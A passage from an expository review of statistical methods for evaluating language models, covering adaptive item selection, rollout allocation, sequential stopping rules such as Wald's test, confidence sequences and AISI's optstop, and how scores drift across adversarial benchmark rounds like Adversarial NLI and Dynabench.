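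Models much stronger than the calibration models pose a harder problem. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items failed by every calibration model all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, and the program has no way to rank them by difficulty. Ling and colleagues note that random sampling can remain competitive after large changes in model performance. Adapting to each model can still protect against some failures of a fixed subset. When Balkır and colleagues ranked three models from families absent from the calibration data, their fixed subset put them in roughly reverse order on both TruthfulQA measures, while the adaptive test had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.87.

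A single ability also cannot describe models with different weaknesses. If one chatbot invents sources only in medicine and another only in law, a medical prompt is hard for the first and easy for the second, so no single difficulty fits both. Curves with several abilities could in principle represent this, but Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with them than with a separate one-ability model for each benchmark.

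Repeated use can make an item bank less useful. Balkır and colleagues warn that if the most informative items are predictable, developers could optimise for those items alone. In Fluid Benchmarking, the first item is always the same, and models of similar ability tend to get similar items after that. ATLAS reduces the problem by picking at random from the five most informative items, and the tests it gave to different models shared 11% to 23% of their items. Zheng and colleagues kept their exam private. Evaluators can also replace items, but they must calibrate the new ones.

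Adaptive tests can also take longer even when they use fewer items. The program needs each result before it can choose the next item, whereas an evaluator can run a fixed sample all at once. If an agent takes an hour per task, 40 adaptive tasks take 40 hours, while 100 random tasks run in parallel take about one hour.

### Allocating rollouts across a fixed set of prompts

An evaluator who only wants to know how one system behaves on a particular set of prompts does not need results from earlier models. She can use every prompt and adapt the number of rollouts for each one. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*.

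Their model gives each prompt its own pass probability and uses a beta distribution to describe the uncertainty. After r passes in n rollouts, the distribution's parameters change from α and β to α + r and β + n − r. They estimate how many prompts have a pass probability above a threshold, such as 90%. This can differ greatly from the number of prompts passed in a single run. On GAIA, a set of web-research questions, an agent passed 17 of 27 questions in one run, but based on repeated rollouts, only about six appeared to have a pass probability above 90%.

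Let g be the current probability that a prompt's pass rate exceeds the threshold. The prompt adds either 1 or 0 to the count, so it contributes g(1 − g) to the variance. The reward for another rollout is the expected fall in this variance. Suppose α and β both start at 1 and the threshold is 90%. A prompt with five passes in five rollouts has g = 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% and a variance of 0.249. Another pass would leave the variance at about 0.250, while a failure would cut g to 15% and the variance to 0.127. The predicted chance of a pass is 6/7, so the expected variance is 0.232 and the reward is 0.017.

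A prompt with two passes in five has a reward below 0.00001 because its pass rate is almost certainly below 90%, so the program runs the next rollout on the prompt with five passes. An evaluator who wanted the average pass rate would do better to choose the prompt with two passes, because its pass rate is less certain. The savings therefore apply to counting the prompts above the threshold, but not necessarily to estimating a failure rate.

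The greedy version of the method uses the mean of each prompt's distribution as the chance of a pass in this calculation, while the Thompson version uses a random draw from the distribution, as CART does. Kher and colleagues compared both versions with equal allocation, which gives every prompt the same number of rollouts, by replaying stored results, usually 1,000 times. The greedy version was slightly more efficient. It needed 43% to 44% fewer rollouts on average than equal allocation on two agent benchmarks, GAIA and the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. On MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two models, it needed over 50% fewer.

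These savings varied with the threshold, from 40% to 67% on GAIA and from 20% to 53% on ALFWorld. On MT-Bench they ranged from 30% to 74% at five thresholds, but at two others greedy selection never reached and held the final accuracy of equal allocation.

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, greedy selection saved nothing at the study's main threshold of 95%, but it saved 54% to 84% at thresholds of 80% or lower. The model refused nearly all the requests almost every time, and each of these needed many rollouts to confirm a refusal rate above 95%. Starting from α = β = 1, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a request's refusal rate exceeds 95%. At a threshold of 80% it takes only 13, which leaves more rollouts for the few uncertain requests.

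Kher and colleagues measured error against their own model's estimate from all the stored rollouts. After an average of ten rollouts per prompt, equal allocation had 3.0 times the error of greedy selection on ALFWorld and 3.4 times on GAIA. When they instead measured error against the number of prompts with an observed pass rate above the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.11. They explain that this count is noisy because it uses only 20 rollouts per prompt. The savings on the agent benchmarks therefore show how quickly greedy selection approaches the model's own final estimate, but they are weaker evidence that it approaches the true count faster.

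As in a fixed test, extra rollouts do not reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

### Do the savings carry over to tests of behaviour?

Most of the IRT studies above tested knowledge, reasoning or the quality of generated text. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated on the others, and compared the rankings from a small test and the full benchmark. The table shows the smallest test at which the adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.90. On SafetyBench, it did not reach 0.90 even with the largest test they tried.

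| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

For ranking, the savings carry over to some behaviour tests but not all. WMDP and SafetyBench are multiple-choice tests. Of the four that judge a model's own responses, three show a clear benefit from adaptive selection. But the advantage can shrink quickly as items are added. On AIR-Bench, the correlations at 38 items were 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random selection. Spagliardi and colleagues think this benchmark has few highly discriminating items and the adaptive test soon uses them up.

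On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items. The poor adaptive result may be partly due to limited calibration data. The researchers had only 29 models and held out ten, so they had to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items from just 19 results.

A correlation of 0.91 among ten assorted models also does not mean that six prompts can separate two versions of one chatbot. AIR-Bench covers 314 risk categories, and a six-item test misses nearly all of them. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, because a model can refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in other text. They also advise against calibration for one-off evaluations.

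Failure rates are harder to recover than rankings. The inverse-probability weights from the previous section do not work if the program always picks the most informative item, and ATLAS's random choice among the top five still excludes most of the item bank. The evaluator then has to rely on the fitted curves to predict failures on items the model was not given.

Those predictions are likely to be least reliable for rare failures. If none of the calibration models failed on a prompt, or all of them did, its difficulty cannot be estimated from their results. Li and colleagues removed items that more than 95% of models passed and items whose results hardly correlated with the total score. This removes easy and faulty questions from a knowledge test, but in a safety test it could also remove a prompt on which one otherwise safe model fails badly. An evaluator can keep such prompts in the bank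 and choose a share of the test items at random, but this reduces the saving.

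## When can testing stop without invalidating the result?

An evaluator can check her results as often as she likes and stop at any point, provided that her statistical method accounts for the repeated checks. The ordinary 95% interval does not, because it assumes that she fixed the sample size in advance and looks only once. If she checks for a significant difference five times and stops at the first one she finds, her false-alarm rate is about 14%, not 5%. Methods that correct for this need a wider interval, a larger maximum sample or a trustworthy prior, but they can halve the average number of tests when the question is simple.

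### Repeated checks

Suppose a developer compares two versions of the chatbot that fail equally often. She checks the results after every 100 prompts and announces a difference as soon as one is significant at the 5% level. Each additional check increases the chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, puts that chance at 14.2% for five equally spaced checks, a figure Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969. Five independent tests would produce a false alarm 22.6% of the time. The rate is lower here because each check includes all the earlier results.

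The table comes from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The last column gives the stricter significance level needed at every check to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

| Equally spaced checks | False-alarm rate at the 5% level | Corrected level per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

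With 1,000 uncorrected checks, the false-alarm rate reaches 53%, and with no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is certain. Pocock gives the example of a lymphoma trial with five planned checks. At the last check, the difference between two drug combinations was significant at the 5% level but not at the corrected 1.58% level, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

The correction requires a larger maximum sample. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 13% with 90% power, a fixed test needs about 2,370 prompts per version. With one check halfway and one at the end, the developer has to plan for up to 2,610. If the rise is real, she will often stop halfway, and will use about 1,840 on average. If the versions do not differ, she will use about 2,570 on average.

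Pocock's method requires the evaluator to decide the number of checks in advance. *Sequential Analysis* also describes alpha spending, which lets the evaluator change the number and timing of checks as long as the results do not influence when they check. Neither method corrects the reported difference, which tends to be an overestimate when a test stops early for significance.

### Stopping on width or flatness

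An evaluator estimating a failure rate may prefer to stop when her interval is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the results as well as the number of tests, so the results affect when she stops, which they wouldn't with a fixed sample size. Suppose the true rate is 10% and she wants an interval of 5 points either side, which should take about 140 tests. If she starts checking after 20 tests, there is a 12% chance that she has seen no failures. The ordinary interval then has zero width, so she stops and reports a failure rate of 0%.

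The Wilson interval makes this much less likely. She would need 35 passes in a row to stop without a failure, which happens 2.5% of the time. Her interval would run from 0% to 9.9% and just miss the true rate.

Stopping because the score looks flat is worse, because a cumulative average flattens anyway as each new test counts for less. A related rule is to stop when the interval is no longer narrowing much, but this does not ensure that the estimate is precise enough to be useful. Suppose the failure rate is 20% and an evaluator stops once another 100 tests would narrow the interval by less than half a percentage point on each side. The evaluator will stop after about 350 tests, with a margin of 4.2 points. Reaching a margin of 2 points would take about 1,540 tests.

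Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried several stopping rules on stored results from 206 vision-language models, using Pocock's correction. Stopping when the interval reached 2.5 points either side of the score required 20% of the 14,400 examples. A margin of 2 points required about 30%, and 1.5 points required about half.

Most of this saving comes from accepting less precision. An evaluator who knew in advance that a precision of 2.5 points was enough, and how variable the results would be, could have drawn a fixed sample of similar size. Sequential checks are useful because evaluators rarely know the variability beforehand.

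A rule that stops testing when returns diminish saved 44% of the examples and lost only 0.13 points of precision. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval from 2.9 points to 2.7, whereas it would have narrowed to about 2.2 if error shrank with the square root of the sample size. Arviv and colleagues explain that the small, variable datasets dominate the error, because the benchmark gives every dataset equal weight. More examples from the large datasets hardly help, so the remedy is to add examples to the small ones.

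They also compared 1,000 pairs of models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the examples. It separated 76% of all pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. But the sequential test could use the whole benchmark for difficult pairs, so this comparison does not show that it separates more pairs than a fixed sample when both use the same number of examples.

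### Wald's test for 5% against 10%

Sometimes an evaluator only has to decide between two failure rates. Suppose 5% is acceptable for the chatbot and 10% is not. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running ratio of the results' probability at a 10% failure rate to their probability at 5%. The ratio starts at 1. A failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. Testing ends when the ratio reaches an upper bound A or a lower bound B.

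The bounds follow from the error rates she will accept. Let α be the chance of deciding on 10% when the rate is 5%, and β the chance of the opposite mistake. Any set of results that takes the ratio to A is at least A times as probable at 10% as at 5%. The chance of correctly deciding on 10%, which is 1 − β, must therefore be at least A times α. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so Wald sets

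A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19. The evaluator can stop after five failures in a row, since 2⁵ = 32, which exceeds 19, or after 55 passes in a row. After 100 tests, she stops if she has seen at least 12 failures or at most three, and otherwise continues.

The logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.693 with each failure and falls by 0.054 with each pass. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average change per test is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.0167. The test ends near −2.94 in 95% of runs and near +2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final value is −2.65. Dividing this by −0.0167 gives an expected length of about 159 tests. If the true failure rate is 10%, the same calculation gives about 128. The actual averages are somewhat higher because the last result usually carries the ratio past the bound.

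A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 290 prompts. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer prompts on average than the sequential test when the true rate is 5% or 10%. The sequential test's advantage over the fixed test shrinks between those rates. At a true rate of 7.2%, where the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, it needs about 230 prompts on average, and a single run can need many more. The result is only a decision between 5% and 10%, not an estimate of the rate.

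### Confidence sequences

To get an interval that she can check at any time, the evaluator can treat Wald's ratio as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit and bets against the claim that the failure rate is m. After each test, her wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − m)

Here x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ is the size of her bet, which she chooses before seeing the result. If the true failure rate is m, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. With m = 5% and λ = 1/0.95, a failure doubles her wealth and a pass multiplies it by 0.947, as in Wald's test.

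A gambler who starts a fair game with one unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If her chance were higher, she could plan to quit at 20 and finish with more than one unit on average, which a fair game does not allow. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the threshold is 1/α units.

The evaluator plays this game against every possible failure rate at once. After each test, her interval consists of the rates against which her wealth is still below 20. There is at most a 5% chance that the intervals ever exclude the true rate, no matter how often she checks the results or why she stops testing. This series of intervals is called a confidence sequence.

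A simple way to bet is to divide the starting unit evenly among all the alternative rates from 0% to 100%, and use Wald's ratio for each one. After f failures in n tests, the total is

wealth against m = 1/((n + 1) × P)

P is the probability of exactly f failures in n tests when the rate is m. The n + 1 appears because, averaged over all the alternative rates, each of the n + 1 possible numbers of failures is equally likely.

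For 20 failures in 100 tests, the confidence sequence gives an interval from 9.3% to 34.8%. The Wilson interval for one planned look runs from 13.3% to 28.9%. The confidence sequence is about 1.6 times as wide, and it would need roughly 300 tests to be as narrow as the 100-test Wilson interval. At 10,000 tests, it is about twice as wide as the Wilson interval for the same number of tests.

In one common case, the freedom to stop at any time requires no extra samples. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more and bets all her wealth on a pass each time. Her wealth against that rate reaches 20 after about 30,000 passes in a row, the same number as in a fixed test. However, a single failure reduces her wealth to zero, so she has to bet only part of it each time if she wants to be able to continue after a failure.

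### Adaptive choice of questions in a confidence sequence

The tests need not all come from the same distribution, as long as each bet would be fair if the claim were true. An evaluator can therefore choose tests adaptively, provided the selection probabilities are known and the weights are suitable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) studies this for Factorized Active Querying, which uses earlier models' results to help choose the questions. One of the paper's methods bets on the weighted accuracy estimate that each answer produces. Another takes the question-level probabilities predicted from past data and the closest set of probabilities whose average is m, and compares how well each set predicts the answer.

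Their adaptive rule chooses questions to make wealth grow against both ends of the current interval, so that the interval shrinks quickly. But questions that are rarely selected have large weights, so the bets must be small enough that one surprising answer cannot push wealth below zero. If h is the lowest selection probability among N questions, the largest positive bet is 1/(m + 1/(Nh)). At m = 50%, the limit is 0.67 for uniform sampling. If the least likely question has a twentieth of its uniform probability, the limit falls to 0.049, about 14 times smaller.

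In simulations with 500 questions, this restriction often outweighed the benefit of choosing informative questions. The betting method needed far more questions with the adaptive rule than with uniform sampling, even when the program was given the true probability of a correct answer to each question. Hsu and Shekhar then simulated five kinds of new model, using predictions based on past results from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. No selection rule was best for all five, but betting with uniform sampling was competitive for all of them.

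Each of the five results comes from only 16 runs, and the program checks a grid of candidate rates, a shortcut that does not fully preserve the guarantee. The limit on bets, however, follows from the mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that each adaptive question was worth four or five random ones, but this saving applies to an interval with a planned sample size. An evaluator who wants to check after every answer cannot assume the same saving.

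### The Bayesian argument

Many Bayesian statisticians think extra checks require no correction. Suppose an evaluator sees three failures in 20 tests, having planned either to run 20 tests or to stop at the third failure. Under both plans, the probability of the results is proportional to p³(1 − p)¹⁷, where p is the failure rate. A Bayesian combines this with a prior (the distribution of plausible rates before the test) to get a posterior (the distribution afterwards), so the same prior gives the same posterior whichever plan she used. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, there is a 91% probability that the failure rate is below 30%.

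The result of a conventional significance test depends on whether the evaluator planned to run 20 tests or to stop at the third failure. If the true failure rate were 30%, the chance of three or fewer failures in 20 planned tests would be 10.7%, while the chance of needing at least 20 tests to reach a third failure would be 4.6%. The same results are therefore significant evidence of a rate below 30%, at the 5% level, only under the second plan. Bayesians consider this absurd because the evaluator's intentions cannot have affected the chatbot.

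Frequentists reply that the stopping plan affects how often the evaluator will be wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 10% and she keeps testing until her 95% Bayesian interval excludes 10%. With a flat prior and a large sample, that interval is close to the ordinary confidence interval, so by Pocock's figures she has about a 37% chance of wrongly excluding 10% within 100 equally spaced checks. With unlimited testing, she is certain to exclude it eventually.

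Both arguments are correct, but they concern different guarantees. If an evaluator tests many systems whose true rates follow her prior, 95% of her Bayesian intervals will contain the true rate under any stopping rule that depends only on the results. Her interval will wrongly exclude 10% for some systems whose rate is 10%, but under a flat prior many more systems have rates close to 10%, and for those it is correct to exclude 10%. A confidence sequence guarantees at least 95% coverage for each possible rate separately, including 10%, and needs no prior. The Bayesian guarantee weakens if the prior is wrong, as a flat prior would be for a series of chatbots that all fail about 1% of the time.

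### optstop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the Bayesian argument to justify optstop, its open-source program for ending evaluations early. The program, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), calculates a 97% Bayesian interval as results arrive and stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. On a scale from 0 to 1, a width of 0.05 means 0.025 either side of the midpoint. Optstop applies one width limit to the repeated rollouts of each item and another to a whole group of items, usually one model on one task.

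The program uses a hierarchical model to score the group. In this model, each item has its own success probability, and these probabilities follow a bell curve on a log-odds scale. The program estimates the curve's centre and spread from the data. It also pulls estimates for items with few rollouts towards the group average, which helps when some items stop earlier than others. The group's score is the average of the estimated probabilities.

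optstop also has a flattening rule as a fallback, which fits a line to recent interval widths and stops when the slope is close to zero. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that at this point "the data has nothing more to tell us", but more independent data would still narrow the interval. Pilditch tested the rule on simulated results with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default. It cut 75% to 81% of rollouts whether the target width was 0.05, 0.01 or 0.005, so it did not deliver the requested precision. At the default settings, the rule would not have ended any of the nine main validation runs.

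When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop by default multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with the limit, and makes the flattening rule five times stricter. A simulation with a true success rate of 0.65% tested this safeguard with the threshold set to 10% instead of 1%. Optstop stopped after 120 rollouts with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, and after 910 rollouts with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. At the default threshold, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered the safeguard.

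The safeguard applies only at the low end of the scale because it is meant to detect rare successes at difficult tasks. An evaluator looking for rare misbehaviour should therefore score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. If she scores passes as 1, a chatbot that misbehaves 0.5% of the time has a success rate of 99.5%, and optstop does not apply the safeguard.

### How well optstop's intervals hold up

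The main validation used three kinds of score (right or wrong, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) at three levels of performance. Each of the nine runs had about 200 items, with ten rollouts per item. Pilditch completed every run and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided 57% to 97% of the rollouts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

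Part of the saving arises because the full runs were larger than necessary. Random samples stopped at the same points gave averages within 0.017 of the full-run score for right-or-wrong answers, and within 0.003 for continuous scores. optstop therefore contributes a way to find a suitable stopping point without knowing the variability in advance.

Agreement with the full run also does not test coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true rate. In the run on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, optstop would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 rollouts. Those 815 are part of the full run, and both scores use the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set of questions would raise both. The same problem affects a second check, in which Pilditch replayed all nine runs in 15 random orders each. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, all 90 early intervals contained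 the full-run score, which he interprets as a check on precision, not coverage. For the ratings from 0 to 10, only 13 of 45 did. He attributes this to the fact that those intervals describe the most common rating, while the full-run score is the average.

An appendix compares the model's intervals with known true rates in a simulation with 20, 50 or 100 items and ten rollouts per item. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time when that rate was between 0% and 100%, and never when it was exactly 0% or 100%. The sample sizes were fixed, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall. The paper reports no similar test in which optstop determined when sampling stopped.

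Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples, differences between items and the indirect way the model estimates the population average. The choice of items can account for nearly all of the shortfall. The interval describes average performance on the items tested, while the simulation's true rate is the average over the population those items were drawn from. In this simulation, half the variance of the score came from the choice of items and half from the rollouts. An interval that ignored the variance from the choice of items would be too narrow by a factor of √2 and would contain the true rate about 82% of the time.

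Uncertainty from the choice of questions doesn't matter to an evaluator who cares only about those questions, but if she wants to generalise beyond them, it can be larger than the margin she asked for. If half the variance on GPQA Diamond lies between questions, the choice of 198 questions alone adds a margin of about 5.4 points either side at the 97% level, while optstop would stop testing at a margin of 2.5 points.

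## What happens to scores when each round's tests target the latest model?

When evaluators write each round's tests against the newest version of a model, comparing scores between rounds cannot show whether the model is improving, because both the model and the difficulty of the tests change. To separate the two changes, they need to keep some tests fixed, run old models on new tests, and retest an unchanged model beside the repaired one.

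Suppose the developer finds prompts on which the chatbot invents a source, retrains it on them, and then looks for prompts that make the new version invent one. The chatbot fails 20% of the tests in both rounds. The new version may be no better than the old one, or it may be much better but facing harder tests.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of this cycle on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers composed sentences they hoped the current model would misjudge, other people checked the answers, and the researchers trained a new model on the results. They collected about 19,000 examples in the first round, 47,000 in the second and 103,000 in the third. They also set aside a test from each round, made up of 1,000 to 1,200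 examples that the round's target model had got wrong.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Model 1, the first target, was a BERT model. Models 2 and 3, the next targets, were RoBERTa models trained on older datasets and data from earlier rounds. The final model was also trained on data from round three. SNLI and MNLI are older tests that don't target a particular model.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
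|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Model 2 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| Model 3 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| Final model | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Each target's score on its own test was 0%, then 19.3%, then 20.4%. The last step suggests almost no progress, but it combines two large changes:

20.4 − 19.3 = (44.3 − 19.3) + (20.4 − 44.3) = 25.0 − 23.9

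On test 2, model 3 was 25.0 points better than model 2. For model 3, test 3 was 23.9 points harder than test 2.

On test 3, by contrast, model 3 scored 1.6 points below model 2, a gap no larger than sampling error. Both comparisons are biased, because test 2 contains only examples that model 2 got wrong and test 3 contains only examples that model 3 got wrong. On SNLI and MNLI, which favour neither model, the two differ by 0.1 points.

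This bias is clearest on test 1, where model 1 scored 0% and a RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6%. The two models were only about 4 points apart on MNLI, so most of the gap on test 1 arose because the writers had searched for model 1's weaknesses and not the RoBERTa model's.

Another possible measure of progress is the share of writers' attempts that exposed a genuine model error. This fell from 18.3% in round one to 8.1% in round two, then rose to 8.6% in round three. Nie and colleagues note that this rate reflects model quality only if the writers and passages are equally good in each round. Round three added news, fiction and other kinds of text, and on Wikipedia passages alone the rate was 6.9%. The researchers also raised the limit on attempts per passage from five to ten after round one. Writers stopped once they succeeded, so the extra attempts went to the hardest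 passages, which would lower the rate even if the model hadn't changed.

### How to link the rounds

The simplest way to link scores across rounds is to test every version on an anchor set, a fixed collection of items. These items should not come from the failures of any version under comparison. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes a scoring platform that tests language-inference models on SNLI, MNLI and all three adversarial rounds, so users can see the fixed and targeted results side by side. An anchor set must be large enough to show the improvement that matters, and developers can overfit to it if they use its scores to make decisions.

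Running an old model on the new tests shows how much harder the tests have become. Suppose a reference chatbot that was never a target fails 15% of the round-one tests and 30% of the round-two tests. If all the tests in a round have the same difficulty, the round-two tests are about 0.89 units harder on the Rasch scale from item response theory. The developer's chatbot still failed 20% of the harder tests, so its ability must have risen by the same amount. The new version would probably fail about 9% of the round-one tests.

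This calculation assumes that the tests became harder by the same amount for every model, which isn't true of targeted tests. When Nie and colleagues trained a third type of model, XLNet, on the same data as the final RoBERTa model, it did worse on SNLI and MNLI but better on test 3 (48.3% against 44.4%), because the writers had aimed test 3 at RoBERTa. Several reference models of different types would give a better estimate of the general change in difficulty.

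### Retesting the failures that a search found

Retesting only the prompts a chatbot failed can make it look better after retraining even if the retraining changed nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts that each fail 10% of the time. About 100 fail in round one. If she retests only those 100 on the same chatbot, about 10 fail again, and she appears to have fixed 90% of the failures. About 90 of the 900 prompts that passed would fail in a second round, but she does not retest them.

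The size of the illusion depends on how much of the variation is within prompts. A prompt with failure probability pᵢ fails two tests in a row with probability pᵢ². Among prompts that failed once, the expected share that passes the second time is therefore the average of pᵢ − pᵢ² divided by the average of pᵢ. The numerator is W, the within-prompt variance from the earlier section on sample sizes, so

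apparent repair of an unchanged model = W/p

Here W is 0.09 and p is 0.1, so the apparent repair, W/p, is 90%. If half the variance lay between prompts, as in the earlier example, W would be 0.045 and the apparent repair would be 45%. The apparent repair would be zero only if each prompt either always failed or always passed.

In Nie and colleagues' results, for example, about a fifth of the failures disappeared without any repair. In rounds two and three, writers made each attempt against a model picked at random from a group that differed only in random seed. Every test example was one that its writer's assigned model had answered incorrectly, yet models 2 and 3 answered 19.3% and 20.4% of their own tests correctly.

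To measure a repair properly, the developer should ignore the rollouts she used to select the 100 prompts, then run each prompt again on both the old and new versions. Suppose retraining halved every prompt's failure probability, from 10% to 5%. With one new rollout per prompt, she would expect about 10 failures from the old version and 5 from the new, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. With ten rollouts per prompt, she would expect about 100 and 50, a difference of more than four standard errors. Rerunning the old version also controls for changes in the evaluation, such as a judge that has become stricter since round one, because they affect both versions' scores.

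She also needs fresh prompts from the same category, because the retrained chatbot may have learned the right answers to the old ones. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an extreme case by training Llama3-8B on the questions of MultiHop-RAG, a test about news articles. The model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 88.5% on those questions, but only from 28.3% to 29.6% on newly generated questions about related material. JudgeAgent normally adjusts difficulty to a model's earlier answers. If it did so separately for the original and trained models, the trained one probably got harder questions, which would hide some real improvement.

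### Twenty rounds with a control

After Adversarial NLI, researchers built the same cycle into Dynabench, a public website where people write examples that a model will misclassify but another person will not (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). It began with four tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. *DynaSent* (2020) reports 121,634 sentences of sentiment data from two rounds. In the first round, the researchers used a model to find difficult sentences in existing text. In the second, people on Dynabench wrote sentences to fool a model trained on the first round's data.

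Two or three rounds are too few to show how such a cycle develops. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on a language-inference task limited to ten passages. It compared training data from three groups of writers. One group saw no model, another wrote against a model that never changed, and the third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, or 11,000 in total, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 passed checks by other people.

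The researchers then trained the same starting model on each group's data and tested it on a fixed set of about 980 examples, which experts had written without targeting a model. For the first four rounds, the data from writers who saw no model gave the highest accuracy. After 20 rounds, the data written against the updated model gave the highest, at 84.4%. The model made 26% fewer errors with this data than with the no-model data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. Human accuracy was 93.2%. A newer model, ALBERT, started at 69.1% and reached 83.1% with the no-model data, 84.6% with the data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with the data written against the updated one.

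Writers defeated the fixed model about equally often throughout, but they defeated the updated model less and less. The updated model had probably improved. If writers had instead been getting tired or running out of ideas about the same ten passages, they would likely have defeated the fixed model less often too.

Wallace and colleagues collected each dataset only once, so differences between the groups of writers may explain part of the final gaps. On two language-inference tests that used other passages, all three trained models performed only about as well as the starting model.

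### Why progress can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version of the cycle. Data are unlimited, but model builders are imperfect, so each new model may fail on up to a share ε of its training data. Testers then find every case in real use that the model gets wrong. The next model's training data give equal weight to the original data and to each earlier model's failures. At the end, all the models decide each case by majority vote.

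Three rounds of this bring a large improvement. This assumes that the original data match real use. The first model fails on at most ε of all cases. The second model's data are half original cases and half first-model failures. Its average failure rate across the two halves is at most ε, so its rate on either half is at most 2ε, and the first two models fail together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. By the same reasoning, the third model fails together with the first on at most 3ε², and together with the second on at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε². The majority vote of the three models is wrong only if at least two fail, so its failure rate is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε², or 0.11% if ε is 1%.

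Further rounds may not help, because every model can fail on the same few prompts. With ε at 10%, Shirali and colleagues' proof works with as few as 800 equally common prompts. Each version fails on 20 of them, one that all versions share and 19 that differ from version to version. A new version therefore fails on 2.5% of the original data and on one in 20, or 5%, of each earlier set of failures. Both figures are within the 10% that the builders are allowed, so the builders never have to fix the shared failure, even though testers report it in every round. After 20 versions, the proof reuses earlier ones, and the vote still gets the shared prompt wrong however many rounds follow.

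In general, the shared core makes up ε²/8 of all cases. This is far below the three-round limit of 11ε², so later rounds can still improve the result considerably. Under the theorem, no number of rounds guarantees a failure rate below ε²/8, but a luckier sequence of models could reach zero. Shirali and colleagues also propose a more complex design, in which nine models vote in groups of three and the groups then vote. With ε at 1%, its guaranteed limit is about 0.05%, half that of the simple design, but it needs three times as many rounds.

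To see whether the problem arises in practice, they simulated the cycle with small models on image and text data for which a perfect score was possible. The vote's average failure rate levelled off above zero in both the 100 runs on images and the 50 on text. On images, the vote's failure rate after four rounds hardly predicted its failure rate after 25 (a correlation of 0.18). Of the mistakes that two models had in common, the share that the vote also made was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.46). On text, this share after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final failure rate. A developer may therefore learn more from the prompts that keep failing across versions than from the overall score.

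The gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after round three are consistent with this theory. Each of their rounds added training data, which can reduce a model's error, whereas the theory assumes unlimited data and a fixed ε. They also scored one retrained model instead of a vote among models.

### Wrong labels accumulate

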